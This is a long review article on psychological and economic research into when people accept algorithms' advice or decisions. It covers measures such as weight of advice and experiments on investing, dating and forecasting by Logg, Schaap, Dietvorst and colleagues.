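# How an algorithm's role, failure rate, perceived capability and human involvement affect whether people accept its decisions

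## The four dimensions and how acceptance is measured

Algorithms forecast demand, screen job applicants, suggest diagnoses and trade shares, which is mostly work that people used to do. Researchers in psychology, economics, marketing and information systems study how people respond to this work. Their central term is acceptance, which means choosing, following or approving of an algorithm's output, whether or not the output deserves it. Algorithm aversion means judging or treating an algorithm less favorably than a human who does the same task no better. Algorithm appreciation means giving an algorithm's output more weight than the same output from a human.

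*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces the idea of algorithm aversion to a 1954 book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that algorithms predict better than human experts, and mentioned that the experts did not believe it. The evidence stayed anecdotal for decades. The term "algorithm aversion" dates from 2015, when Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people turn away from a forecasting algorithm after seeing it err. Other experiments suggested the opposite.

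In *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?*, Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020) reviewed 84 experiments from 29 publications. They looked for people who chose humans over algorithms, used human support more often or rated a human's actions more favourably. They concluded that four features of the algorithm influence whether people respond like this: its role (whether it advises or decides), its failure rate, its perceived capability (what people believe it can do), and the degree of human involvement in its work. They added two features of the human alternative: expertise, which distinguishes a surgeon from a passer-by, and social distance, which is smaller for a friend than for a stranger and smallest for oneself.

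The human belongs in the list because research on aversion compares the algorithm with a human who could do the same job, as *Algorithm aversion*, an explainer from the Bavarian research institute bidt, points out. A result can therefore change with either the algorithm or the human. Older studies of technology acceptance examine whether people will take up a system considered by itself.

### Who decides and who takes part

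Role refers to who has authority over the outcome. An advisory algorithm makes a recommendation and a person decides. An autonomous algorithm, which much of the literature calls "performative", decides and acts without any further decision by the user, so using one is delegation. In *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed 118 experiments from fields as different as economics and aeronautics. They proposed sorting the studies of decision-making by who holds the authority, hoping this would reconcile at least some of the findings of aversion to algorithms with the findings of appreciation.

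Human involvement covers the work people do around the decision, such as supplying inputs, adjusting the calculation or checking the result. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes from 136 studies, places involvement on a scale from a single starting command to repeated rounds of input and feedback.

Role and involvement can vary separately. For example, an algorithm that manages savings might analyze the market on its own and send the saver a list of shares to buy, which the saver is free to ignore. Its role is advisory, and the saver has almost no involvement. Another version might have the saver set a risk limit, exclude industries and correct its assumptions every month, and then buy shares without asking for approval. Its role is autonomous, even though the saver is highly involved.

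The algorithm's role and human involvement overlap when a person checks its decisions. If the owner has to approve each purchase before payment, the owner makes the decision and the algorithm is an adviser. If the owner reviews the purchases at the end of the month, the algorithm has still made the decision. The phrase "with human oversight" covers both arrangements, so a participant who reads it could picture either.

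Published materials contain the same overlap. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) told some participants that they had the final say over an investment, and told others that the choice would happen automatically, that they could not influence it, and that the money would leave their account by itself. The two conditions differ clearly in the algorithm's role, but they also differ somewhat in human involvement, since people who faced the automatic choice could neither make the decision nor influence it. Li and colleagues coded a system as performative when it acts "with little or no human intervention", so a study of such a system will tend to count as low in involvement too.

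### A record and a belief

Failure rate is the share of cases in which the algorithm is wrong or, when the algorithm forecasts a number, the size of its typical error. Researchers can calculate either one by comparing the algorithm's outputs with the correct answers, without studying users. Perceived capability is what people believe the algorithm can do, usually compared with a human, so researchers have to study people to measure it.

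An algorithm's failure rate can fall for years without changing what people believe about its capability, and an advertisement can raise that belief without changing the failure rate. In an experiment, however, a single sentence often changes both. Suppose participants read that a model is right 90% of the time and an expert 80%. They learn that the model fails in 10% of cases and that it fails half as often as the expert, which they might not have believed otherwise. If more of them then choose the model, the experimenter cannot tell whether a 10% failure rate was low enough for them or whether they would have chosen the better of the two at any failure rate.

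Leaving out the expert's figure does not fully separate the model's failure rate from its ranking against the expert, because participants told only that the model is right 90% of the time have to guess the expert's score. Someone who imagines an expert at 95% will rank the model lower, even though its failure rate is the same. A cleaner design would keep the model at 90% and move the expert from 80% to 95%, which changes only the ranking. It would then compare a 90% model and an 80% expert with a 70% model and a 60% expert, which keeps the gap the same but makes both fail more often.

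Li and colleagues had to separate capability from reliability, their nearest equivalent to a low failure rate, across dozens of studies. They gave a study a 1 for capability if people perceived the AI as more capable than humans at the task, and a 1 for reliability if the AI's results had little error. The 90-and-80 sentence would qualify for both. Their definition of attitudinal acceptance also includes positive beliefs about an AI's capabilities or reliability, so in some rating studies a belief in capability could count as both a cause of acceptance and a part of it. This problem is less likely in studies that record what people do.

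### Choices, bonuses, estimates and ratings

The simplest way to measure acceptance is to have participants choose between an algorithm and a human, then calculate the percentage who chose each. Schaap and colleagues instead used a seven-point scale from "definitely the expert" to "definitely the algorithm", with 4 meaning no preference. The scale distinguishes weak preferences from strong ones, while a forced choice counts them the same.

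Researchers also measure choices in field experiments. Chugunova and Sele describe one on sales calls for financial services, in which chatbots that did not disclose their identity sold about as much as experienced human workers. When customers learned before the call that the seller was a chatbot, purchase rates fell by almost 80%. The customers said the chatbot knew less and had less empathy, but the call data showed no difference in performance, so the drop closely fits the definition of algorithm aversion.

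Paid reliance ties participants' earnings to the source they choose, giving them a stake in the choice that a questionnaire may lack. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to estimate where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. Before estimating, each person chose whether an algorithm's or a human's estimate would determine their bonus, which ran from $0.10 for an answer within six ranks of the truth to $1.00 for an exact one. Anyone who chose the source they thought less accurate could therefore expect a smaller bonus.

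For numerical advice the standard measure is weight of advice. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate. Then:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 100, receives the advice 140 and finishes at 120 has moved 20 of the 40 units towards the advice, so the weight is 20/40 = 0.5. Staying at 100 gives 0 and adopting 140 gives 1. A few people move away from the advice or overshoot it, which produces values below 0 or above 1, and Logg and colleagues changed these to 0 and 1 respectively. When the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined.

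Weight of advice has a benchmark, which choices and ratings mostly lack. When advice comes from one randomly selected person, the most accurate policy is generally to average it with one's own estimate, which gives it a weight of 0.5. People usually give advice a weight of only 0.30 to 0.35, so they discount it even when it comes from a human. A weight of 0.35 on an algorithm's advice is therefore evidence of aversion only if people give the same advice more weight when it is attributed to a human.

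Logg and colleagues compared how much weight people give advice when they think it comes from an algorithm and when they think it comes from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the correct answer. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, against 0.30 among those who thought it came from other participants. People also gave more weight to algorithmic advice when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how someone would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). When 119 academic researchers were asked to predict the dating result, on average they expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight.

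Finally, researchers can ask people to rate their opinions, such as how much they trust the algorithm or how comfortable they would be with its decision. They often collect these ratings in vignette experiments, in which people read about a situation and say how they would respond. Vignettes are cheap to run and can cover decisions that would be unethical to stage, such as a prison sentence. However, people may not act as they say they would. Schaap and colleagues cite evidence that a stated preference for human advice does not predict whether people use that advice.

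Percentages, weights and seven-point ratings cannot go into one average as they stand, so comparing studies takes a common unit. The usual one is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. In the version that Li and colleagues use,

d = (average for AI − average for human) / pooled standard deviation

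and the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the mean of the two squared standard deviations. In the photograph experiment the averages were 0.45 and 0.30 and the standard deviations 0.37 and 0.35. The pooled value is 0.36, and d = 0.15/0.36, or about 0.42. If individual answers follow a bell curve, a d of that size puts the average person in the algorithm group above roughly 66% of the human group. A negative d would mean that the human source did better. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

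Li and colleagues used this unit to check whether the kind of measure matters. After adjusting for the other features of the studies, they found acceptance lower by 0.27 in behaviour than in attitudes. Without the adjustment, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the finding is uncertain. A more serious limit is that only 7 of their 287 effect sizes came from real-world settings. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments and found smaller effects in studies that were closer to real life. They propose that consumers' resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

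### The human on the other side

Some experiments show each participant only the algorithm or only the human, while others show both. Participants who see only the algorithm compare it with whatever human comes to mind, or with nothing. Seeing both makes differences easier to judge, including differences that exist only because the researcher wrote them into the descriptions. In AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023), Schaap gives the example of participants choosing between a diagnosis from a doctor with human empathy and one from a robot that is good at calculation. Many prefer empathy, but it is hard to learn much about doctors and robots from this because the descriptions gave them different strengths. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a paper on when people rely on AI, points to research in which the framing of the human and the algorithm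 changed how competent each seemed, which produced aversion to the algorithm in some cases and appreciation of it in others.

Showing both options does not by itself turn people against the algorithm. Logg and colleagues repeated the photograph task with 154 people. Those who saw only one adviser gave a weight of 0.50 to advice from the algorithm and 0.35 to advice from another participant. Of the 52 who could choose their adviser, 39 (75%) picked the algorithm. Across all their studies, Li and colleagues likewise found almost no average difference between experiments that present both options and those that present one (0.01 in units of d). Even with an average near zero, side-by-side comparison could help the algorithm in one study and hurt it in another, depending on how the researcher describes the two options.

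Money appears to make more of a difference. In the same meta-analysis, acceptance was 0.36 higher in studies that offered participants extra incentives. A bonus may lead people who dislike algorithms in the abstract to reconsider, because a poor choice would lose them money. But incentives were not randomly assigned across studies, so some of the difference could come from the tasks. Researchers can reward accuracy only on tasks with a correct answer, and those may be the tasks that people consider suitable for an algorithm anyway.

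Acceptance also depends on whose judgement the algorithm is compared with. In the airline task, 88% of participants staked their bonus on the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66% did when the alternative was their own. Their confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both situations (3.80 and 3.72 on the study's scale), but they were more confident in themselves (2.86) than in a stranger (2.53). The 22-point drop therefore seems to come from people's opinion of themselves, and researchers who compare an algorithm only with the participant's own judgement can mistake overconfidence for distrust of algorithms.

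Comparing an algorithm with an expert raises a different problem. Promberger and Baron asked people to imagine themselves as patients and found that they followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Logg and colleagues object that there is no clear standard for how much weight a single expert deserves, so it is unclear what this preference proves. Participants may have reasonably assumed that the doctor was better.

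The expertise of the person receiving advice can also mislead researchers. Logg and colleagues asked 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals the same questions, mostly about business and world politics. The online participants gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. A researcher who had measured only the professionals' response to the algorithm would have concluded that they showed algorithm aversion.

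*An Integrative Perspective on Algorithm Aversion and Appreciation in Decision-Making* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2024) sorts studies into four set-ups, according to whether participants evaluate algorithms, human advisers, their own judgement or some combination. It also distinguishes the algorithm as a computational procedure from the algorithm embedded in an object. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, the most common kind of answer, at 42%, was mathematics, an equation or a calculation. A study that uses a talking robot also measures responses to something other than a computational procedure.

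### Aversion and justified refusal

In their 2020 review, Jussupow and colleagues defined aversion as a biased assessment of the algorithm that shows in worse behaviour and attitudes towards it than towards a human. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (2020), which covers 61 articles published between 1950 and 2018, defines it more narrowly as the reluctance of human forecasters to use algorithms that are superior but imperfect. Both definitions treat aversion as a mistake, so researchers have to know that the person is mistaken before they can apply either one.

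The 2024 note by Jussupow and colleagues defines aversion as a preference for humans over algorithms in decision-making. An experiment can observe this preference, but whether it is mistaken depends on how accurate the algorithm and the human are at the task and on what else the person wants from the decision. In a forecasting task with a bonus for accuracy, someone who chooses an expert who is 80% accurate over a model that is 90% accurate lowers their expected bonus. The same preference would be reasonable if the expert were 90% accurate and the model 80%.

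People do not always accept an algorithm's decisions just because they are accurate. *Just Because We Can, Doesn't Mean We Should* argues that people may refuse algorithmic decision-making because of their values, whereas earlier work mostly attributed refusal to bias and irrationality. A defendant, for example, can reasonably want to be sentenced by a judge who is accountable for the decision.

Algorithm appreciation also needs careful interpretation, because people can accept advice that makes their judgments worse. Logg and colleagues asked the security professionals whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016. The advice put the chance at 12%, but one did so on 29 December. Anyone who had moved from 50% to 12% would have scored 1, for full acceptance, and made a worse forecast. Appropriate reliance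 means following the algorithm when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Weight of advice cannot measure this unless the researcher also accounts for the quality of the advice.

People can favour an algorithm's advice over a person's and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314. The best weights would have been about 0.5 for the person's advice and 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34.

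## Advice or automatic decision: experiments on investing and dating

When Logg and colleagues asked people to guess a weight or forecast the song charts, the participants received advice but always made the final estimate themselves. They relied more on the same number when it came from an algorithm than when it came from other people.

Both labels could be true because the advice was an average of earlier guesses, and averaging is a simple algorithm. In the photograph task, one group read that an algorithm had run calculations on the estimates of past participants. The other read that the number was the average estimate of past participants. Although the descriptions differed by little more than the word "algorithm", people gave the advice one and a half times as much weight when it was attributed to an algorithm. Their confidence in their answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, also rose by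 about 9 points after advice from the algorithm, compared with about 4 points after advice from people. Participants who were better with numbers gave the algorithm's advice somewhat more weight, while older participants gave it as much weight as younger ones.

Forecasts of share prices produced the opposite result. In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (2009), Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues gave two groups identical advice, a single forecast and a range. They told one group that the advice came from a human expert and the other that it came from a statistical method. The group that was told it came from an expert gave it more weight.

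These results are compatible if people rank an expert above a statistical method and a statistical method above a group of strangers. The experiments also used different tasks and different names for the machine ("statistical method" and "algorithm"), so the expert's status is only the most likely explanation.

Castelo and colleagues suggest another explanation, reported in a Boston University article on the work of Logg and colleagues. The participants who appreciated algorithms were deciding for other people, whereas studies of aversion mostly asked people to decide for themselves. Decisions for others feel more distant, which may make a calculation seem more suitable. The airline task counts against this explanation, because participants staked their own bonus and most chose the algorithm.

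### Taking away the final say

The airline task is also the closest Logg and colleagues came to studying delegation. Participants committed before seeing any facts about the state, and the algorithm's answer then counted regardless of what they later thought of it. But no participant could choose between having the algorithm advise them and having it decide alone, so the task cannot isolate the effect of the algorithm's role.

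To isolate the effect of who has the final say, researchers have to vary it while keeping the promised result the same. Schaap and colleagues did this in three vignette experiments with 1,192 people, published in 2023. They preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Each participant read about one decision-maker, either a human or an algorithm, that offered a high or a low benefit and either left the user in control or did not. Benefits and control affected acceptance, but whether the decision-maker was human made little difference.

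In their 2025 follow-up, Schaap and colleagues instead showed an algorithm and a human expert side by side. They asked 211 British adults to imagine investing 10% of their monthly income. In the advisory version, participants read "you have final say over the decision", and they could refuse the transfer from their bank account. In the autonomous version, they read "the decision is made for you", and the transfer was automatic.

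The estimated profit was either 3% or 21%, below or above the roughly 10% that Schaap and colleagues took as an average stock market return. They varied control and profit separately for the algorithm and the expert, which made 16 versions. In one version, the expert gave advice with an estimated profit of 3%, while the algorithm decided alone with an estimated profit of 21%, so participants had to give up either the final say or most of the profit.

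The next experiment used real money. Each of 210 participants received £1 to invest in a share price movement that would play out within minutes, and was told that the investment could gain or lose. Those who picked an option that gave them control then saw one button to buy and another to abort and keep the £1. In the last experiment, another 210 people imagined a dating service in which an expert or an algorithm found them a match. The benefit was now accuracy, at 75% or 95%. The paper's abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but these three samples add up to 631.

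The table shows how many points on the seven-point scale each feature moved the average answer towards the option that had it. The percentage in brackets is eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that the feature accounts for.

| Feature | Investing, imagined | Investing, paid | Dating, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm offers the higher benefit | 2.40 (25.5%) | 2.04 (24.8%) | 1.30 (10.1%) |
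| Expert offers the higher benefit | 2.13 (20.1%) | 1.85 (21.4%) | 1.21 (7.5%) |
| Algorithm leaves the user the final say | 0.50 (1.4%) | no reliable effect (0.5%) | 1.70 (14.8%) |
| Expert leaves the user the final say | 0.67 (2.0%) | no reliable effect (under 0.1%) | 1.69 (13.3%) |

Profit mattered far more than control in the imagined investment, and control had no detectable effect in the paid one. In dating, control mattered more than accuracy.

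### People resist human deciders too

If people object to automatic decisions because a machine makes them, losing the final say should hurt the algorithm more than the expert. The difference is easy to calculate:

extra penalty for the algorithm = (points lost when the algorithm decides alone) − (points lost when the expert decides alone)

For the imagined investment this gives 0.50 − 0.67 = −0.17, and for dating 1.70 − 1.69 = 0.01. An expert who moved people's money without asking lost about as much support as an algorithm that did the same. A researcher who tests only algorithms and finds that people prefer the one that advises has therefore shown that people dislike losing the decision. To show algorithm aversion, the researcher would also have to show that people mind less when a human makes the decision for them.

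Comparing an autonomous algorithm with a human adviser is even more misleading. In the dating experiment, where scores below the midpoint of 4 favored the expert, people averaged about 3.1 when both offered the same control, a mild preference for the expert. When only the expert left them the final say, the average was 2.22, a strong preference for the expert that looks like clear algorithm aversion. When only the algorithm left them the final say, the average was 5.55, a strong preference for the algorithm.

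The reported averages also allow a rough estimate of what people do when they must choose between control and a better result. In the imagined investment, people averaged 6.20 across versions with and without control when only the algorithm promised the high profit. Subtracting half of each control effect (0.25 and 0.33) gives about 5.6 for the case where the algorithm decides alone and the expert only advises. Most people would apparently hand over the decision for the extra 18 percentage points of profit.

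For dating, the estimate starts from the average of 2.22 for an expert who advises and an algorithm that decides. Giving the algorithm 95% accuracy and the expert 75% adds 0.65 and 0.60, half of each accuracy effect. This brings the average to about 3.5, slightly on the expert's side. The estimate is less certain because the features interacted more in the dating experiment.

How much control seems to matter relative to benefits depends partly on the benefits the researchers chose. If the investing experiments had compared profits of 9% and 11%, control might have mattered more than profit there too. Benefits may have had a smaller effect in dating only because a 20-point difference in matching accuracy impresses people less than an 18-point difference in profit. But control also had a larger effect in dating, 1.7 points compared with 0.5 to 0.7 in investing, and the choice of benefits does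 not easily explain that.

The paid experiment is weak evidence for Schaap and colleagues' conclusion that control is unimportant when real stakes are involved. They chose the sample size to detect medium effects, but control had only a small effect on imagined investing, so a second sample of the same size could easily have missed it. The stakes were also tiny. Participants who gave up control risked £1 that the researchers had just given them, whereas the imagined version involved letting someone take a tenth of their income from their bank account every month. Participants in the paid experiment may have cared less about control because they had so little to lose.

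### When people still lean towards the human

Across all versions of the investing experiments, the average answer did not differ reliably from the midpoint, either when imagined (3.75) or when paid (4.09). In dating, the average was 3.5, a small but reliable preference for the human expert (d = −0.23). Schaap and colleagues suggest that people see dating as more subjective than investing and prefer a human where success is harder to define.

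Subjectivity cannot be the whole explanation, because in a dating task the participants of Logg and colleagues gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to people's when predicting how much a stranger called Julia or Mike would like someone. The human alternative was a group of 48 ordinary people, while the British participants could choose an expert. They were also judging somebody else's date. The suggestion by Castelo and colleagues fits better here than it did in the airline task. People may be happy to use an algorithm to predict how a stranger's date will go and still want a person to arrange their own.

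Surveys about serious risks show a much stronger preference for humans. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should decide in ten situations, most of which involved such risks. A strong majority in every country preferred a human. Some participants received no further information, while others read a short description of the human's expertise, the data behind the algorithm, or both.

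These samples represent the public better than British volunteers on a survey website do, so the result is good evidence of what people say when asked in general terms. It is weaker evidence that people object to algorithms as such, because a description of someone's expertise does not tell participants how often that person is right, and they may have assumed that the human would decide better. Schaap and colleagues removed much of that guesswork by stating the expected result for both options, and the preference for humans became small or disappeared. They tested only investing and dating, so it is uncertain whether the preference would also shrink in decisions about serious risks.

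### Professionals who use an algorithm

An algorithm can also have an advisory or leading role in a service that a human provides. *Consumer reactions to professionals who use decision aids* (Palmeira and Spassova, 2015) reports three online experiments that described professionals who based their recommendations on their own expertise alone, a decision aid alone, or both. Earlier research had found that customers think less of professionals who use such aids, but Palmeira and Spassova found this reaction only when the aid replaced the professional's judgement. Participants who could compare the two preferred a professional who combined expertise with an aid to one who relied on expertise alone.

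Customers' wish to control the decision cannot easily explain this result, because they received a recommendation in every version and were equally free to ignore it whether it came from a program or an expert. The versions differed in what the professional contributed. Customers may have thought that a recommendation would be worse without human judgement, or that a professional who only passes on a program's output has not earned the fee. Either way, they were content for an algorithm to be used as long as an expert was also involved.

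Clients and experts may also object for different reasons when an algorithm goes from advising a doctor or banker to deciding autonomously. Clients lose a human expert, while the doctor or banker loses control over the decision. An experiment on one group will therefore not necessarily predict how the other responds.

### How much people pay to keep a decision

Ratings show that people like to have the final say, but not how much money it is worth to them. *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, describes a way to measure that value. The researchers gave participants a series of choices between keeping a decision and ceding it to an algorithm, and varied the money at stake. The point at which a person switches to the algorithm shows how much they want to keep the decision.

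Suppose someone would earn £6 on average from their own answers and £8 from the algorithm's. If they knew this and cared only about money, they would pay any fee below £2 to hand over the decision. If they refuse to hand it over until they get an extra £1, they are turning down almost £9 to earn £6, so keeping the decision is worth about £3 to them.

The £3 could reflect a mistaken belief about the algorithm or a dislike of using it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates the two in an economic model. A person in the model sees an imperfect sign of how good a piece of work is, knows whether a human or an algorithm produced it, and approves the work if

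expected quality ≥ c

where c is the person's dislike of work from that source. Someone can reject an algorithm's work because they expect it to be poor or because c is high. Better information about quality corrects the expectation but does not change c. If aversion disappears once people know how good the work is, it came from their beliefs.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf ran their experiment with and without information about the algorithm's performance. People were more willing to rely on the algorithm when they had this information, so some of their reluctance had come from underestimating it. According to Antoniou, they still used it less than they should have. They may have wanted to keep control, or they may have been overconfident, since people who knew how well the algorithm performed could still have overestimated themselves.

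People seem less reluctant to use an algorithm when they have to hand over the decision either way. Antoniou describes a paid experiment by Germann and Merkle in which investors chose between a human and an algorithmic intermediary. They had no strong preference and looked mainly at the returns. This agrees with Schaap and colleagues' investing experiments and suggests that the main obstacle is giving up one's own judgement. Moral decisions may be different, since people in an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl hesitated to delegate them to a machine.

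In Antoniou's own experiment, participants judged whether the answers to five economic questions were correct, after learning that either human economists or chatbots had written them. They did not favour the humans' answers. Because they did not hand over any decisions, this result belongs with those on advice, where people are often comfortable with an algorithm.

### Why people hold on to decisions

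People may want control for its own sake. Schaap and colleagues draw on long-standing psychological theories that people need to feel that their actions are their own. Such a need should make people resist a human decider as much as an algorithmic one, and participants did so in both imagined settings. The need does not easily explain why control had no detectable effect in the paid investment, unless it is weaker when the decision is trivial.

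Having the final say is also useful because it lets people turn down a bad share or an unappealing date. The stated profit was 21% whether or not participants had the final say, but those who expected to reject the worst suggestions could reasonably hope for more. This advantage applies whether a human or an algorithm decides, so it would produce much the same results as a need for control. It also fits the paid experiment, where the final say could protect only £1. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling participants that people who reject suggestions do no better on average. Participants who still wanted the final say would then want control for its own sake.

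Having a decision taken over may also threaten people's sense of competence, because it implies that they could not have decided well enough themselves. If so, people who are proud of their skill should resist most. Logg and colleagues studied national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often than the online participants did. When both groups received an algorithm's advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate because they gave the advice so little weight. But they discounted advice from every source, so they seem to have been defending their own judgement in general. They also kept the final say, and might have reacted differently to losing it.

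The difference between investing and dating fits this explanation too. Only 6.6% of participants in the imagined investment and 11% in the paid one had a background in finance, so few had expertise to defend, whereas nearly everyone considers themselves the best judge of whom they want to meet. But a date is more personal than a share, so people could want to choose their own dates even if they felt no threat to their competence.

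Responsibility for bad outcomes could make people more or less willing to delegate a decision. People who decide for themselves take the blame if the decision goes wrong, so those who fear blame have a reason to delegate. But a fund manager who must answer to clients no matter who decided has a reason to keep the final say. People may also want a decider they can hold to account, which is easier with an expert than with an algorithm. If so, an algorithm that decides alone should lose more support than an expert who does the same, but Schaap and colleagues found no such difference.

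However, their experiments were a poor test of responsibility because participants were accountable only to themselves. In the paid investment, participants stated their preference before they learned the outcome. Everyone who went ahead then received £1.21, the highest profit on offer, so nobody had a loss to explain.

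## Watching an algorithm fail: experiments on forecasting

Schaap and colleagues told their participants how much profit or accuracy to expect from each option, but never showed them an algorithm getting a forecast wrong. People who work with a forecasting algorithm see its record, which nearly always contains errors. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published five experiments, with 2,367 participants, on how seeing an algorithm's record changes people's willingness to use it.

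### Betting on a statistical model

In three of the experiments, participants in a laboratory played a university admissions officer. They received information from the applications of real MBA students, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each student's success as a percentile among classmates. Success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years after graduation. In the other two experiments, which ran online, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task Logg and colleagues later borrowed. For each task the researchers built a statistical model that used the same kinds of information as the participants.

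In four of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to groups. One group made practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each one. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true answers. A third made forecasts and saw the model's next to their own, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. The human forecasts were the participant's own in most experiments and a stranger's in the last one.

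The choice was binding. In the first laboratory experiment, it applied to ten forecasts, and participants earned $1 for each one that fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. Online, it applied to a single forecast, which earned them $1 if it was exactly right and $0.15 less for every rank of error.

The model's forecasts were more accurate than participants' throughout, and relying on them would have earned participants more. In the first laboratory experiment, the model was off by 22.1 percentiles on average and participants by 26.6, so participants would have earned $1.78 using the model and $1.38 using their own forecasts. In the larger online experiment, the model was off by 4.3 ranks and participants by 8.3, and the average bonus would have been $0.49 with the model's forecasts and $0.30 with participants' own.

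*Reproducing the original findings*, a chapter of an online guide to replication, recounts the choices people made in the larger online experiment, using the original data. The table combines these counts with ratings that Dietvorst and colleagues published. Confidence runs from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The last two columns show how many of the 50 states people expected each forecaster to rank exactly right.

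| Seen before choosing | Chose the model | Confidence in model | Confidence in self | Exact hits expected from model | Exact hits expected from self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 of 267 (54%) | 3.75 | 2.92 | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) | 3.61 | 2.78 | 25.2 | 8.4 |
| Model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) | 3.34 | 2.83 | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) | 3.36 | 2.90 | 15.8 | 8.6 |

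Of the people who had not seen the model's forecasts, 57% chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own errors made almost no difference to people's choices, since 51% of those who had made practice forecasts chose the model, as did 49% of the rest.

The effect varied in size between experiments. The published test results can be converted into phi, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

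phi = √(chi-squared / number of people)

The difference between people who saw both forecasters and people who had not seen the model has an effect size (phi) of 0.38 in the first laboratory experiment and 0.23 in the one with a stranger. In the online experiments it is only 0.12 and 0.15.

### Why beating the human did not save the model

Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who watched both forecasters (83%) saw the model make the smaller average error during practice. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had not seen it make forecasts, although in the smaller online experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

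The confidence ratings suggest how this can happen. In the larger online experiment, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model 0.83 points higher than their confidence in themselves. Among those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own, the gap was 0.46 points. In the first laboratory experiment, the gap disappeared (2.63 for the model and 2.66 for themselves). Participants who were equally confident in both mostly bet on the human. People therefore tended to choose the model only when they were clearly more confident in it, and watching it err reduced that difference in confidence.

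Some of the lost confidence was justified. People who had not seen either forecaster perform expected about 30 exactly correct forecasts from the model and about 17 from themselves. The model actually made 6, and participants made about 2. People who had watched both expected roughly half as many from each. They still expected about 1.8 times as many from the model as from themselves, so by this measure, someone who only wanted the better forecaster had no reason to switch away from the model.

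Their estimates of the average error look more like a bias. People who had watched both forecasters thought that the model missed by 6.5 ranks and that they themselves missed by 8.3. They were right about themselves, but the model had missed by only 4.4. People who had seen nothing gave a closer estimate of the model's error, 5.1. In the smaller online experiment, by contrast, people who had watched both forecasters gave a lower estimate of the model's error (6.1) than people who had seen nothing (7.5).

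Participants gave all these ratings after making their choice. Those who had just bet on themselves may have rated the model lower to justify the bet, so the ratings cannot prove that lost confidence caused the choice.

### Expecting perfection

In all four groups of the larger online experiment, participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Even among the individuals who held this view, seeing the model perform reduced the share who chose it from 63% to 55%. This does not fit an old explanation for algorithm aversion, which is that people want a perfect forecast and think a human is more likely to produce one.

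The results give little support to another version of the explanation, that people expect machines to be perfect and feel disappointed when they are not. The 30 hits people expected from the model fit this version, but they expected too much of themselves as well. In the smaller online experiment, participants also rated how the model had performed compared with their expectations, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The two groups that had watched it gave average ratings of 2.99 and 3.11, so on average they thought it had done about as well as they expected.

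People may instead hold an algorithm to a fixed standard. An article from Chicago Booth, where Dietvorst works, describes a later study in which participants believed that an algorithm would forecast better than they would. They still used their own forecasts after learning that it usually missed their performance goal. Dietvorst thinks people default to human judgment and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than the human. This would explain how participants could reject the model even though they considered it the better forecaster.

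How people are paid can affect what accuracy they consider good enough. In one of the 2015 laboratory experiments, all 206 participants saw both forecasters. Some earned $1 for each forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, others had to come within 5, and the rest were paid more for a smaller average error. Those with the easy target chose the model least often. They were about as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves (3.20 compared with 2.67), so they had less need of the model.

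### Forgiving people but not machines

Dietvorst and colleagues instead favored the explanation that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their example, a driver who leaves the usual route and arrives late shrugs off the mistake, but loses confidence in a navigation device that makes the same one.

That example combines leniency towards humans with leniency towards oneself. The last laboratory experiment helps to separate the two, because each participant saw the record of a stranger from the first experiment. Compared with the control group, people who had watched only the model had 0.44 points less confidence in it, and people who had watched only the stranger had 0.32 points less confidence in the stranger. In the first experiment, where the human was the participant, the corresponding drops were 0.55 and 0.23. People lost confidence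 in a human who erred, at least when it was somebody else, but they lost more confidence in the model, although its errors were smaller.

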